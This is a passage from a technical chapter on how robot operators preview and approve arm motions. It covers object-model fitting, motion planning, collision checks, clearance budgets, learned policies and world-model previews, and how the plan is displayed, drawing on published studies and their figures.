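NASA developed a similar idea for its Valkyrie humanoid and also used it at the December 2013 trials. *Affordance Templates for Shared Robot Control* (Hart, Dinh and Hambuchen, 2014) describes an affordance template as a graphical object that contains a model of the item to be handled and the goals for handling it.

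To turn a valve, the operator manually moved a wheel template until it lay over the valve in the point cloud. Coloured virtual hands around the wheel marked where the robot's hand should be before the grasp, during it and at the end of the turn. The operator could adjust any of these positions, then send them to the robot as goals. The team also made templates for opening doors, connecting hoses, walking, and climbing ladders and stairs.

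This version let the operator guide the robot at the level of objects, but without a full preview of its motion. Hart and colleagues planned to add a motion planner that would show the robot's expected movement and check whether the arm could reach a hand position after the operator adjusted it. The templates also specified only positions, so an operator could define how far to turn a stiff valve but not how much force to use.

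The following year, Hart, Dinh and Hambuchen (2015) listed four robots that had used the templates: Valkyrie, NASA's Robonaut 2, the University of Texas's Dreamer and Willow Garage's PR2. This suggests that goals attached to an object carry over from one robot to another, although a grasp designed for one hand won't necessarily suit another.

### Moving a virtual hand or a virtual object

When there is no suitable template, the operator can drag a virtual hand to where the real one should go. This works on an object of any shape, but the operator has to set three position coordinates and three angles correctly and know which grasps the gripper can manage.

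Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Scene Editing as Teleoperation*, removed the robot from the user's screen. Users dragged virtual copies of objects to where the objects should end up, and the software worked out the grasp and the motion. The test task was to place parts in matching cavities in a tray. From a single depth image, one neural network separated the parts and another filled in the surfaces that the camera couldn't see. The user then dragged each part's virtual copy roughly into place, and a third network snapped it into its cavity.

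Li and colleagues trained this last network to correct placements up to 2.8 centimetres off along each axis and 27.5 degrees off in rotation. In simulation, its average errors were 3.9 millimetres and 4.9 degrees when it started from a rough placement, and 10.8 millimetres and 29.6 degrees when it did not. The rough placement also showed which cavity the user meant. Without user input, two other methods often chose the wrong one.

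Ten people without robotics expertise tried the system on a real arm. They did four assembly tasks with scene editing and four with a second interface, in which they set the gripper's position and orientation for one pick and one placement at a time. With scene editing:

- the success rate was 33.1% higher;
- users spent 27 seconds less specifying what they wanted;
- execution took 12 seconds longer, because the networks needed time to run;
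- users rated the mental demand 39.2% lower.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the gripper interface. Users couldn't start another placement after two minutes on a two-part task or three minutes on a three-part one, so slowness also reduced their successes. The snapping network helped only the people who moved objects. The study supports the object-moving interface as a whole, but we can't tell how much of the gain came from moving objects instead of grippers.

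Users of scene editing never saw the robot and started it by uploading the finished scene. This works for an open tray, but in the canister's room the arm has to pass pipes and shelves, so the operator would still need to preview its motion before approving it.

### Pointing by looking

With an eye tracker, an operator can select an object without using their hands, but people look at many things that they don't want a robot to touch. Researchers call this the Midas-touch problem, after the king who turned everything he touched into gold. The lunar arm system that He and colleagues built avoids this problem by highlighting the object the operator is looking at and waiting for a button press before the arm moves.

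Several rules reduce mistaken selections. The user can select only rocks when the gripper is empty, and only places to put a rock down when it is holding one. The software also accepts a gaze that falls up to one degree outside a target, which is about 2.6 centimetres at a distance of 1.5 metres. If two targets lie within that margin, the user must look directly at one of them.

Sixteen people tested the system on a simulated rover arm in virtual reality. They moved rocks either with a joystick or by using gaze and a button to have the robot grasp or place the rock by itself. The target was either a platform 30 centimetres across or a 10-centimetre cell on it. Participants worked with no second task, with simple audio checks to acknowledge, or with audio alarms to tell apart. Each person moved three rocks in each of the 12 combinations.

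| Measure | Joystick | Gaze and button |
|---|---|---|
| Time per rock | 47.65 s | 18.43 s |
| Time spent grasping | 27.8 s | 6.6 s |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 32.54 | 18.26 |
| Average placement error, large target | 7.50 cm | 6.29 cm |
| Average placement error, small target | 2.43 cm | 4.12 cm |
| Successful placements, small target | 135 of 144 | 126 of 144 |

Every placement on the large target succeeded with both methods. The audio task also slowed people less, on average, when they used gaze.

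Most of the time saved came from the grasp, which the robot did by itself using exact rock positions from the simulator. A real system would have to find the rocks first and would sometimes make mistakes. The results support having the operator choose a target and delegate the motion to the robot, but they provide little evidence on whether gaze is a better way to choose it than a mouse or touchscreen, because the study tested neither. A mouse seems the obvious choice for an operator at a desk with a free hand, while gaze is more attractive for an astronaut whose hands are occupied.

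Joystick users may have done better on the small target because they could correct the rock's position until they let go of it, whereas the point where gaze users were looking became the robot's goal as soon as they pressed the button. Letting gaze users adjust the marked spot before confirming it might have prevented some of the misses. The button also set the arm moving immediately, so participants confirmed a target without approving a planned motion.

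### Missing objects

The most dangerous error may be leaving an object out of the scene model. Wozniak, Stower and colleagues (2023) point out in *What You See Is (not) What You Get* that a robot may collide with something it has failed to detect. In their virtual reality system, the planner avoids the objects in the virtual scene, so an object missing from that scene can't affect the path.

The user finds objects missing from the virtual scene by comparing it with the camera picture, which the software can project onto the virtual table. The user can then move the arm's camera for a better angle, or pick the missing object from a menu and place it in the scene by hand. The planner then treats the placed object as an obstacle.

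The researchers then tested the manual remedy with 56 people, who each used both a virtual reality headset and an ordinary screen with a mouse and keyboard. As Wozniak, Stower and colleagues (2023) report in *Happily Error After*, a hammer, a screwdriver and a banana lay in front of a real robot arm, and the software deliberately left one of them out of the virtual scene. Participants had to add it, watch the virtual robot pick it up, and then send the same movement to the real robot. They did this four times with each interface, and the first attempt counted as training. The averages for that training attempt were:

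| Measure | Headset | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Time to add the missing object | 80.69 s | 35.36 s |
| Time from adding it to ordering the pick-up | 135.24 s | 114.01 s |
| Distance from the real object | 5 cm | 4 cm |
| Times the person added the object | 1.15 | 3.07 |

The differences in the second and third rows were not statistically significant. Over the next three attempts, people became faster with the headset but not with the screen, and the headset was no longer worse overall for adding the object. They still added the object more often on the screen, perhaps because they had trouble putting it where they wanted. The researchers again found no difference in accuracy. Most participants preferred the headset, although some expected discomfort or a headache from wearing it for longer.

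An error of four or five centimetres is large for a grasp. A gripper that opens to eight centimetres has only 1.5 centimetres to spare on each side of an object five centimetres wide. Wozniak and colleagues caution that their distance measure ignored rotation and used the centre of a box drawn around the object. Still, the result suggests that fitting software should refine a beginner's placement before the arm moves.

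Every attempt in this study had a missing object, so the results show how well people repair a known kind of fault, not how often they would notice one during routine work. Many participants also moved objects the software had detected to try to improve their positions, and tried to rotate objects when rotation did not affect the grasp. An interface that showed how accurate a model needs to be could spare operators some of this work.

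### Misplaced and mistaken objects

An operator who checks a model's fit only against the camera picture will tend to miss errors in depth. Suppose the canister is 20 centimetres wide and 1.5 metres away, so that it spans 80 pixels in the earlier example. If the fit puts the model ten centimetres too far back along the camera's line of sight, it appears in the same place in the picture and only five pixels narrower. From the side, the gap between the model and the measured points is easy to see.

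If two identical valves sit side by side, the software can fit its model to the wrong one perfectly, and no measure of how well the model matches the points will reveal the mistake. The operator has to recognise the right valve from something else, such as its tag number or the pipe it belongs to. The camera picture needs to show enough of the surroundings for this, because a tight close-up of either valve would look the same.

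### Why the fit needs its own confirmation

Director's drill sequence had separate prompts for the fitted model and the planned reach. Dropping the first prompt and catching a bad fit when the preview plays might seem simpler.

The preview shows the virtual hand closing on the object model. If the model is ten centimetres too far back or on the wrong valve, the planner aims for the wrong place, but the animation still shows a neat grasp. The operator can notice the error only by looking past the moving robot and comparing the model with the measured points or the camera picture. The operator gets a separate prompt to make this comparison while nothing is moving on the screen.

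Saving time is a weaker reason to check the fit before planning. Suppose one fit in ten is bad, a check takes five seconds, and planning and previewing a motion takes 25. Over ten objects, the checks take 50 seconds and save at most 25 seconds of wasted planning. The main benefit of the extra prompt is catching bad fits that the operator would have approved in the preview. But confirming could become a habit, as it could with the mapping robot's requests. Requiring the operator to view the model from the side, or to read out the valve's tag number, makes the prompt harder to answer without looking.

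A second person can do the check if one is available. Director copied every change in an object model to all the operators' screens, so one operator could correct the fit while another ran the task. A confirmation goes out of date when the robot or the object moves. In the MIT team's laboratory trials with hand-aligned models, the operator aligned the valve model to plan the walk, then aligned it again with the point cloud after the robot reached the valve.

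## Planning the motion and simulating it

Once the operator has confirmed the canister's model, the software has a target position and orientation for the hand. Because the robot's motors turn its joints, the planner has to find joint angles that give the hand that position and orientation, and then a way to get there without hitting anything.

### From a hand position to joint angles

Calculating the hand's position from the joint angles has exactly one answer. The reverse calculation, called inverse kinematics, can have several answers or none. Take a flat arm with two links, 0.5 and 0.4 metres long, that has to reach a point 0.7 metres from its shoulder. If $\theta$ is the angle by which the elbow bends from straight, then

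$$\cos\theta = \frac{0.7^2-0.5^2-0.4^2}{2\times 0.5\times 0.4} = 0.2,$$

which gives 78.5 degrees in either direction. The elbow can point to either side, and there may be a pipe on one of them. For a point one metre away, the formula gives a cosine above 1, which means the arm can't reach it. An arm with seven joints usually has a continuous range of answers, just as a person can swing an elbow while the palm stays flat on a table.

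Fallon and colleagues chose among the answers by looking for the posture closest to a preferred one:

$$\min_q\ (q_{\text{rest}}-q)^{T}\,W\,(q_{\text{rest}}-q) \quad\text{subject to}\quad f_i(q)\le b_i .$$

Here $q$ is the list of joint angles, $W$ sets the penalty for moving each joint away from its preferred angle, and each $f_i(q)\le b_i$ is a constraint. A constraint could keep a joint within its range, hold the hand at a given pose, point it in a given direction, or keep the robot balanced. Describing the MIT humanoid's posture and position took 34 numbers, and the software found one solution in about ten milliseconds.

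### From joint angles to a trajectory

A good final posture isn't enough, because the arm could hit something on the way. In trajectory optimisation, the planner divides the motion into a series of postures, $q_1$ to $q_K$, and adjusts them all together. In simplified form, the problem is

$$\min_{q_1,\dots,q_K}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(w_1\lVert q_k-q_{\text{rest}}\rVert^2+w_2\lVert\dot q_k\rVert^2+w_3\lVert\ddot q_k\rVert^2\Big)$$

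subject to

$$q_{\min}\le q_k\le q_{\max},\qquad D(q_k)\ge s,\qquad |\tau_k|\le\tau_{\max},\qquad \lVert\mathbf{h}(q_K)-\mathbf{g}_{\text{room}}\rVert\le\varepsilon .$$

The sum penalises awkward postures, high speeds and abrupt changes of speed, weighted by $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ respectively. The first constraint keeps every joint within its range. $D(q_k)$ is the distance from the robot to the nearest obstacle, and $s$ is the clearance the designer requires. $\tau_k$ lists the torques, or turning forces, the motors must supply. The last constraint brings the hand to the grip position, as in the earlier formula for stored grips.

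Fallon and colleagues solved a problem of this kind, without the torque limits, in 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for five postures. *cuRoboV2* (Sundaralingam, Murali and Birchfield, 2026) describes a planner that includes torque limits and clearance from measured surfaces, and penalises energy use.

An optimiser starts from a rough guess at the route and improves it in small steps, so it can get stuck. If the guess runs straight through a thick pipe, a small shift to either side may not bring the arm any closer to clearing it. Sampling planners avoid this by trying random postures. They grow one tree of collision-free postures from the start and another from the goal until the two meet. The resulting route goes round the pipe but is often jagged.

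Planners can combine the two methods. The planner in *cuRoboV2-Fast* (Sundaralingam, Murali and Birchfield, 2026) first tries to optimise a straight line between the start and goal postures. If that fails, it grows trees to find a route, then shortens and optimises it. A last step changes the speed along the path without changing the path. Random sampling can give a different route each time, so the software must send the robot the exact trajectory the operator previewed and approved instead of planning again after approval.

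When the planner found no solution, the MIT team's software told the operator, who could change the constraints and try again. The software could also loosen the constraints automatically until a plan existed, and report how far it had loosened them. That report matters when the operator decides whether to approve the motion. If the software has widened the permitted hand error from 5 to 30 millimetres, the animation will still look smooth, but the hand may stop beside the canister.

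### Checking for collisions

A common way to check a posture is to represent the arm as a set of spheres and the room as a distance map, a 3D grid in which each cell holds the distance to the nearest measured surface. If a sphere with a radius of 5 centimetres has its centre 7 centimetres from a pipe, the clearance is 2 centimetres. The software repeats this for every sphere in every posture and also checks the robot's links against one another.

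Errors in the map carry over into the collision check. Sundaralingam and colleagues tested what share of true collisions their maps would detect in a scanned bedroom. The cuRoboV2 maps detected 92.5% with a 10-millimetre scan grid and 97.0% with a 20-millimetre one. The maps missed some surfaces and added some false ones, because the software has to filter out noise without losing real surfaces. These percentages cover only places where the map and a rival method both had distances to compare, so they don't measure the risk from surfaces that no camera saw.

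The designer has to decide whether the planner treats unseen space as empty or solid. If the planner assumes it is empty, it may send the robot's elbow into a hose hidden behind a canister. If it assumes the space is solid, it may find no path, because much of a cluttered room is hidden from any one camera. Treating unseen space as solid is safer around hazardous material, but it only works if the robot can look from several positions before it reaches.

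The software can also miss collisions that occur between checks. An elbow moving at one metre per second travels five centimetres between checks that are 50 milliseconds apart, and a thin cable could lie in that gap. The software can check more often, which takes more computing time, or make the virtual arm thicker, which rules out some tight but safe paths.

### Director's choices in 2015 and current planners

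At the 2015 finals, the MIT team's planner did not check for collisions. Marion and colleagues had software that could, but it took 10 to 60 seconds per plan, needed a model of the obstacles that was hard to build from sensor data, and sometimes produced needlessly complicated or awkward plans. Collisions were rare in the competition's arm tasks, so the team removed the collision constraints and relied on the operator to spot problems in the preview.

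Planning has since become much faster. Sundaralingam and colleagues tested their planners on 2,600 problems involving a seven-joint arm moving through clutter. The cuRoboV2 planner took about 42 milliseconds on a graphics processor, including the torque limits. Its successor averaged 4.4 milliseconds with a three-kilogram load and a newer processor. These figures are for a single arm with a ready-made model of the obstacles, so we can't compare them directly with the MIT team's figures for a humanoid.

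Computing time is no longer a good reason to have the operator check for collisions by eye. In a test with a real arm and a stereo camera, the newer planner accounted for only 1% of a pick-and-drop cycle that averaged 5.93 seconds. In preview-and-approve control, nearly all the waiting will be for the person. A designer can use the spare computing time to offer another route moments after a rejection, or to test the same plan against several possible canister positions.

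The MIT team's other two difficulties remain. The obstacle model depends on what the sensors can detect, and a path that avoids every obstacle can still be too roundabout for an operator to judge easily.

Newer planners also catch a fault that an operator cannot see. A motion that is safe with an empty hand may require more torque than the motors can supply once the hand holds something heavy. When Sundaralingam and colleagues added a three-kilogram load, planners that ignored torque still found valid plans for 72% to 77% of the problems, while their own planner did so for 99.7%. The developers ran this comparison themselves and checked the limits by calculation, not with real lifts. The result is believable because the cause is simple mechanics. The software does need to know the weight of the load, because a plan computed for a three-kilogram canister gives no assurance if the canister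 is full and weighs eight.

### Three kinds of preview

An operator may see much the same animation from three very different calculations.

| Preview | What the software calculates | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinematic animation | The robot's pose at each moment, from the planned joint angles | A wrong target, a detour, an awkward elbow, a collision that happens to be in view | Collisions hidden from the viewpoint, overloaded motors, slipping or tipping, objects missing from the scene model |
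| Collision-checked animation | The same poses, plus the distance to every modelled surface | Collisions and narrow gaps, including those out of view | Slipping or tipping, objects missing from the scene model |
| Physics simulation | Forces, contacts and the resulting motion of robot and objects | Slipping, tipping, overloaded motors, loss of balance | Objects missing from the scene model, effects of a wrong weight, friction or stiffness |

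A kinematic animation shows only the intended motion, and nothing stops the drawn arm from passing through a wall. The animation is still useful, and *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends inspecting such previews for collisions and for bad inverse kinematics solutions, such as an elbow on the wrong side. *RoboDoctor* (2026), which describes software for supervising learned robot behaviour, notes that a kinematic preview does not show how closely the arm will follow the plan, whether objects will move, whether there will be contact, or whether the task will succeed.

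A collision-checked animation adds a calculation that doesn't depend on the viewpoint. The check is weakest during the grasp, because the fingers have to touch the canister and the software must therefore allow contact between the two, at least for the last few centimetres. Once contact is allowed, the check can't distinguish a firm grip from fingers that push the canister over.

A physics simulation can show the difference, if its assumptions are right. Suppose two fingers squeeze a five-kilogram canister from opposite sides with a force of 60 newtons each. Friction holds the canister if

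$$2\mu N \ge mg,$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, $N$ the force of each finger, and $mg$ the canister's weight, about 49 newtons. With $\mu=0.5$, friction can hold up to 60 newtons and the simulated lift succeeds. If the real canister is wet and $\mu$ is 0.3, the limit is 36 newtons and the canister slides out. The operator has watched a realistic simulation of the wrong canister.

The software could instead simulate the lift many times with different values for weight and friction, and show the operator how many runs failed. This needs a fast simulator, which the MIT team did not have. Director could simulate a walking plan on the sensed terrain before the robot carried it out, but at less than a tenth of real time, so an eight-second motion took more than 80 seconds. The team didn't use the simulation during the competition and relied on the planner's balance constraints. The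 simulation speed was for a whole humanoid on 2015 computers, so it is a poor guide to how long a single arm would take now. Even with faster computers, the friction coefficient would still be unknown, because nobody at a hazardous site can walk up to the canister and measure it.

A collision-checked preview is usually enough for a long reach through free space. Simulating the physics is worthwhile when the plan depends on force, as in lifting, pulling a stuck door or pushing a drum, and someone knows at least roughly what weights and surfaces are involved.

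### A clearance budget

Suppose the planned path takes the forearm past a pipe with 20 millimetres to spare. The real gap may be smaller, because the real arm and pipe are not exactly where the scene model puts them. Let the calibration error, the mismatch between the arm's measured and true position, be up to 5 millimetres. The fitted model of the pipe may be 10 millimetres off, and the arm may stray 10 millimetres from its planned path. If all three errors close the gap, they add up to

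$$5+10+10 = 25\ \text{mm},$$

and the arm hits the pipe. If the errors are independent, they will rarely all be large and in the same direction. The usual way to combine them is the root sum of squares:

$$\sqrt{5^2+10^2+10^2} = 15\ \text{mm}.$$

On this reckoning, the arm passes with 5 millimetres to spare.

The combined error can exceed the second result, and how often it does depends on where the three figures came from. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution and each figure is a bound of two standard deviations, which covers about 95% of cases. Then the combined standard deviation is 7.5 millimetres, and the chance of using up all 20 millimetres is about 0.4% per pass. If the figures are instead typical errors of one standard deviation each, the chance is about 9%. If an engineer writes "10 mm" in a specification without stating which kind of figure it is, the estimated risk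 can be wrong by a factor of more than twenty.

Calibration alone can determine whether a 20-millimetre clearance is enough. Fallon and colleagues reduced their robot's hand-position error from more than 3 centimetres to roughly half a centimetre by tracking markers on its body and correcting the joint readings. Before the correction, the error alone could have exceeded the clearance. Some uncertainty returned whenever the robot was switched off, so a start-up routine moved the joints to known positions and updated the corrections. Unlike random wobble, a calibration error tends to be similar each time the arm returns to the same posture. Ten safe passes by the pipe are therefore good evidence about the next one only if nobody has restarted, knocked or re-equipped the arm since.

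Small angles make things much worse. If the gripper now holds a rod that extends 0.6 metres from the wrist, and the rod is tilted two degrees from its planned direction, its far end is out of place by

$$0.6 \times \sin 2^\circ \approx 0.021\ \text{m},$$

or 21 millimetres. With the other three errors, the total at the rod's end is 46 millimetres in the worst case and about 26 by root sum of squares. Both are more than the 20 millimetres available. To bring the second figure down to 20, the tilt would have to stay below about 1.3 degrees, and that would leave nothing to spare. It is easier to choose a path with a wider gap, or to hold the rod closer to its end of travel by the pipe, which shortens the lever.

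Error in the distance map also uses up some of the planned gap. In a demonstration on a real arm, Sundaralingam and colleagues used cells 20 millimetres across, as wide as the planned gap itself. Cells of that size are reasonable for avoiding an obstacle in open space but too coarse for moving an arm between pipes.

The preview should show the operator the smallest gap on the path, where it occurs, and how much clearance the errors require, for example "20 mm planned, 26 mm needed". An ordinary preview shows the 20-millimetre gap only as a strip of background between the arm and the pipe, so the operator naturally concludes that the arm will fit. Drawing the moving parts 26 millimetres thicker would make the shortfall visible, because they would then overlap the pipe. The preview should also state the assumed load and identify any surface near the path that the sensors have not measured.

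When the planned gap is smaller than the required clearance, the software shouldn't submit the plan for routine approval. A person can't judge a six-millimetre shortfall by looking at a screen, and can fairly assume that a submitted plan has passed the checks that a computer does better.

### When a learned policy produces the motion

In the methods described so far, a complete trajectory exists before the robot moves. Many newer robots instead use a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images into the robot's next actions. Developers train it on recorded demonstrations, often of people steering the robot. A vision-language-action model is a learned policy that also takes a written instruction, such as "put the canister in the bin".

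Such a policy typically produces a short sequence of actions, the robot carries out some of them, and the policy then produces a new sequence from new images. This lets the robot respond if the canister shifts, but the person approving the motion can't inspect all of it in advance, because the later part hasn't been generated yet.

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives typical figures. Its policies produced bursts of 30 actions to be carried out at 20 per second, so each burst covered 1.5 seconds. After ten actions, or half a second, a new burst replaced the rest of the old one. A ten-second task would need 20 bursts. If an operator took five seconds to approve each, the approvals would take 100 seconds.

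A designer can ask the operator to approve something that covers more than one burst of motion but is less specific than a trajectory, or can keep each burst fixed long enough for the operator to inspect it.

### Approving a subgoal

The operator can approve where the hand or object should end up and leave the route to the policy. This takes few decisions, but the operator won't know where the elbow will go, and the policy may not reach the target. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, compared several ways to guide a policy on 34 simulated kitchen tasks, with ten runs of each. The policy alone succeeded in 45% of runs. Using software to steer it towards a position that a person had specified raised this to 66%, and steering it towards a desired future state raised it to 80%. Even if a person had approved the right target, the robot would still have failed in a fifth to a third of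 the guided runs.

A safer version is to let the learned model choose the target and have an ordinary planner compute the route. *Auriga Technical Report* (StellarEdge AI Technical Team, 2026) describes a test of such a design in simulation. A general-purpose AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, decided what to grasp and where to put it. Before the arm moved, the surrounding software paused the simulation, planned the complete sequence of arm motions, and showed the model the path with warnings about narrow clearances. If the arm missed a tolerance at any stage, the software stopped it and reported the deviation.

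In a set of 210 test runs, this arrangement succeeded in 59.2%. A simpler interface, in which the same model moved the arm step by step without seeing the route first, succeeded in 22.5%. When the researchers let the model move objects directly, without the arm, it succeeded in 76.2%. Most of the simpler interface's failures therefore came from carrying out the motion rather than from choosing the wrong object.

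The two interfaces differed in many ways besides the preview, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to it. The reviewer was also an AI model, and its results don't show how well a person would do. But the design shows that a system can use a learned model and still produce a complete trajectory for inspection, provided the model supplies the goals and a planner computes the path.

### Approving a burst

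Another option is to hold each burst unchanged until someone accepts it, as RoboDoctor's software does. The software produces a proposal and a kinematic preview without moving the robot. A separate command then releases the first part of that exact proposal, at most 16 steps. A new camera observation cancels the old proposal, so nobody can release a burst based on an outdated image.

This comes closest to strict preview-and-approve control, since the robot carries out only what the preview showed. At 20 actions per second, however, 16 steps last 0.8 seconds, so the preview would show the gripper moving only a few centimetres and the operator would have to guess what the policy would do next. A series of bursts that each look harmless can move the arm into a position that is hard to get out of. Longer bursts show more, but the robot then moves for longer without a new image, which removes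 the main advantage of a learned policy.

Jiang and colleagues kept the robot moving while the operator wore a headset that displayed the next 1.5 seconds of gripper motion in the real workspace. The operator could veto a motion that looked wrong by holding a trigger to take over, but did not approve motions in advance. The display traced only the gripper's two fingertips, so it would not have shown the robot's elbow about to strike a pipe.

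The preview seems useful for its purpose, which was to collect corrections for training. Jiang and colleagues trained policies with a method that compares rejected motions with the operator's corrections. Across four tasks, success rose from 16–48% with ordinary corrections to 40–68% with corrections made using the preview. With a simpler training method, the preview gave no consistent advantage. Each figure is based on 25 trials, and none measures how many bad motions the operator stopped in time. The preview soon stops being useful as link delay increases. With a two-second round trip, the robot would have finished the displayed motion before the operator's reaction could reach it.

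### Approving a predicted rollout

The most ambitious option is to predict the whole task with a world model, a neural network that generates video of what should happen if the robot carries out given actions. The policy can treat the last generated frame as a new camera image and use it to produce the next burst of actions. Repeating these steps produces a video of the complete task, called a rollout, without moving the robot.

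The videos are least reliable when the robot touches something, which is when the operator most needs them. According to *RoboWorld* (2026), the generated scene is usually stable until contact, after which the object may change shape or fall apart. The operator can at least see that such a video is wrong, so a convincing mistake is more dangerous. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a real robot failed to pick up a piece of fruit, while the video generated from the same starting image and actions showed a successful grasp. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) describes the general problem that a model can produce plausible arm motion and still be wrong about whether the gripper touches the object or moves it.

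These errors lean towards success. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports a test with 240 action sequences from four policies, in which the true outcomes came from a conventional simulator. The line that best fitted the baseline models' predictions was

$$\text{predicted success} = 0.919 \times \text{true success} + 0.087 .$$

For a policy that truly succeeds 10% of the time, this gives a prediction of about 18%. The baseline models tended to show failed grasps as completed. An improved model removed most of this bias and reduced the average error in the success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

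However, success rates are the wrong measure for approval. They help a developer choose between policies, where a false success and a false failure cancel out in the total. But an operator deciding about one canister needs to know whether the one video of it is right. The same caution applies to *PlayWorld* (2026), whose predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.88 with real ones. *PlayWorld* explains that prediction is hard because small errors in the timing or force of a contact can change the outcome entirely.

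Errors also accumulate as the video gets longer, because each burst starts from the last generated frame. If every burst had an independent 95% chance of being predicted correctly, a rollout of 20 bursts would be entirely correct only 36% of the time. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes a second network that scores the reliability of each eight-frame piece of video. The score was meant for training policies, but a preview could use a similar one to mark the point after which the operator should not trust the video.

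Even a perfect prediction would not bind the robot to the predicted motion. When the real robot starts to move, its policy receives real images, which differ slightly from the generated ones, and may output different actions. Some policies also include randomness, so their actions can vary even when the images are identical. The operator would therefore have approved only an example of what the robot might do. To hold the robot to the approved motion, the software would have to replay the recorded actions exactly, or stop the robot as soon as it departed from them by more than a set amount.

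For a hazardous site today, the sensible choice is to have the operator approve a target and a planned route, as in the StellarEdge design, and to use a learned policy only for short parts of the motion where contact makes planning difficult. A predicted video may help the operator notice that a policy would attempt the wrong task, but it is weak evidence that a particular grasp will hold.

### Blending in place of approval

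Zhou and colleagues took a different approach and let the operator correct a learned policy while it was moving. Their system, SAPS, mixes the two commands with the weighted average given earlier for continuous blending, where $\alpha$ is the machine's share. If the operator's gamepad is idle, $\alpha$ is 1 and the policy has full control. When the operator moves the stick, one of three rules applies. Under takeover, the operator gets full control. Under equal blending, each side gets half. The third rule depends on how well the two commands agree:

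$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-6c}},$$

where $c$ is 1 if the commands point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The policy's share is then almost 100%, 50% or almost zero.

Fourteen people tried the system in simulation, and 13 of them also used a real robot arm, which they watched through a webcam. The tasks included stacking cups and taking a pen out of a cup.

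| Measure | Policy alone | Gamepad alone | Takeover | Equal blending | Agreement rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, simulation | 8.3% | 44.0% | 65.5% | 44.0% | 75.0% |
| Success, real arm | 8.3% | 34.5% | 77.4% | 64.3% | 67.2% |
| Share of time under human input, real arm | 0% | 100% | 44.3% | 45.4% | 43.0% |
| Workload rating (0 to 100), real arm | – | 53.8 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 41.2 |

All three rules gave significantly more successes than the gamepad alone on the real arm, but only the agreement rule did in simulation. Equal blending was no better than the gamepad alone there, probably because one task required the operator to push steadily against the policy, and having half the control wasn't enough.

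The results are good evidence that a person and a mediocre policy can do better together than either does alone, but the size of the advantage depends on the test conditions. Participants had three minutes of practice, and attempts on the real arm ended after 50 seconds or as soon as an object fell over. In a separate simulated test, tripling the time limit raised expert users' success with the gamepad alone from 47% to 87% of subtasks. One very experienced user with quadriplegia who tried SAPS preferred the gamepad alone.

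Blending also creates motions that neither the operator nor the policy chose. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that if the policy steers left around an obstacle while the operator wants to go right, the blended motion can hit it. Their software doesn't estimate contact or safety to prevent this. Takeover avoids blending, but the operator has to notice the danger and react while the arm is moving. Commands in the study took about 15 milliseconds to reach the arm from the controller, so we can't apply the results to a link with a delay of several seconds.

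## Showing the plan and asking for approval

A planned trajectory is a long list of joint angles. Nobody can tell from the numbers whether the robot's elbow will hit a pipe, so the operator has to judge the plan from what the interface draws.

### What belongs on the screen

The screen should show the robot twice, once in its present pose and once as a copy that moves through the plan. Director's view for setting manual goals shows a translucent robot in the present pose and a solid one in the goal pose. If the animated copy starts from a pose that the real arm isn't in, the operator can see the mismatch before approving the plan.

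Each copy of the robot needs a label, because an operator who mistakes a commanded pose for a measured one may believe that the arm has already cleared an obstacle. Boston Engineering (2022), which led an independent evaluation of the 2015 finals for DARPA, describes teams that drew two robots in the scene from the last camera picture or scan. One showed the robot's pose when that data arrived, and the other, a "ghost", showed its current pose, using joint angles sent over the slow link. Elsewhere the company uses "ghost" for the pose that the operator has commanded.

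When only the slow link was open, these ghosts let the operator compare the two robots and see how far the real one had moved since the last scan. In a complete blackout, the drawn robot follows only the commands, whether or not the real robot has obeyed them. Boston Engineering recommends displaying both the last reported pose and the commanded pose, and separating measured data from estimates.

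The display should show the point cloud's age and how far the robot has travelled since the scan. At the finals, some robots performed an entire grasping motion with the valve beside the hand. This can happen when a robot loses track of its position within an old point cloud. If a wheeled robot has driven two metres since its last scan and its position estimate drifts by 2% of the distance, the scene model is four centimetres out of place, but the preview still shows a perfect grasp. For an arm bolted to the floor of an undisturbed room, a ten-minute-old scan may be as good as a new one.

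Director also drew object models over the camera picture, which helps the operator spot a sideways error in the fit. These models must be updated when the objects move. If the canister's model stays on the floor after the lift, the preview of the next motion shows an empty hand clearing a shelf that the canister would hit. In the surprise task of moving a plug between two sockets, the drawn plug usually stayed put when the robot moved the real one. At least one team, AIST, corrected the plug's model in the gripper, using a camera on the robot's other hand. Old models also cause trouble, as in one run where a virtual valve was still on the screen while the team worked on other tasks.

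The preview should show the smallest gap, the required clearance, and where the fingers are supposed to touch the canister. The operator can then easily recognise contact anywhere else as a fault. Space that the sensors have not measured needs its own shading, because on a plain background it would look the same as space measured to be empty.

Putting all of this on one screen can hide the motion. In the MIT team's interface from the 2013 trials, the operator had to hide the point cloud manually to examine a planned motion. Doing so uncovers the arm but also hides the pipe it might hit. Drawing the robot as translucent usually works better, and the software can restore any hidden layers before it lets the operator approve the plan.

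### Replaying the motion

In a replay of an eight-second reach, the forearm may pass a pipe in 0.4 seconds, too quickly for the operator to check carefully. At quarter speed the pass lasts 1.6 seconds, but the whole replay takes 32 seconds. A time slider lets the operator go straight to the moment when the arm is closest to the pipe and step through the postures around it. The operator should also watch the motion at its real speed, since a slow replay makes a fast swing with a heavy load look gentle.

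A gap looks narrower when the operator views it at an angle. If $g$ is its true width and $\varphi$ is the angle by which it is turned away from the screen, its apparent width is about

$$g\cos\varphi.$$

With the 600-pixel focal length from the earlier example, a 20-millimetre gap 1.5 metres away is eight pixels wide when the operator views it straight on. At 60 degrees from straight on, it shrinks to four pixels, and at 90 degrees it disappears and the arm overlaps the pipe on the screen.

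If the operator can see background between the arm and the pipe, the two are not touching in the scene model at that moment. An overlap on the screen could mean that the arm is hitting the pipe or only passing in front of it. The operator needs another viewpoint to tell which, because a wrong guess can mean missing a fault or rejecting a sound plan. The software already calculates the nearest points on the arm and the pipe, and can turn the view until the line between them is parallel to the screen. Boston Engineering recommends showing the same data from two perspectives at once.

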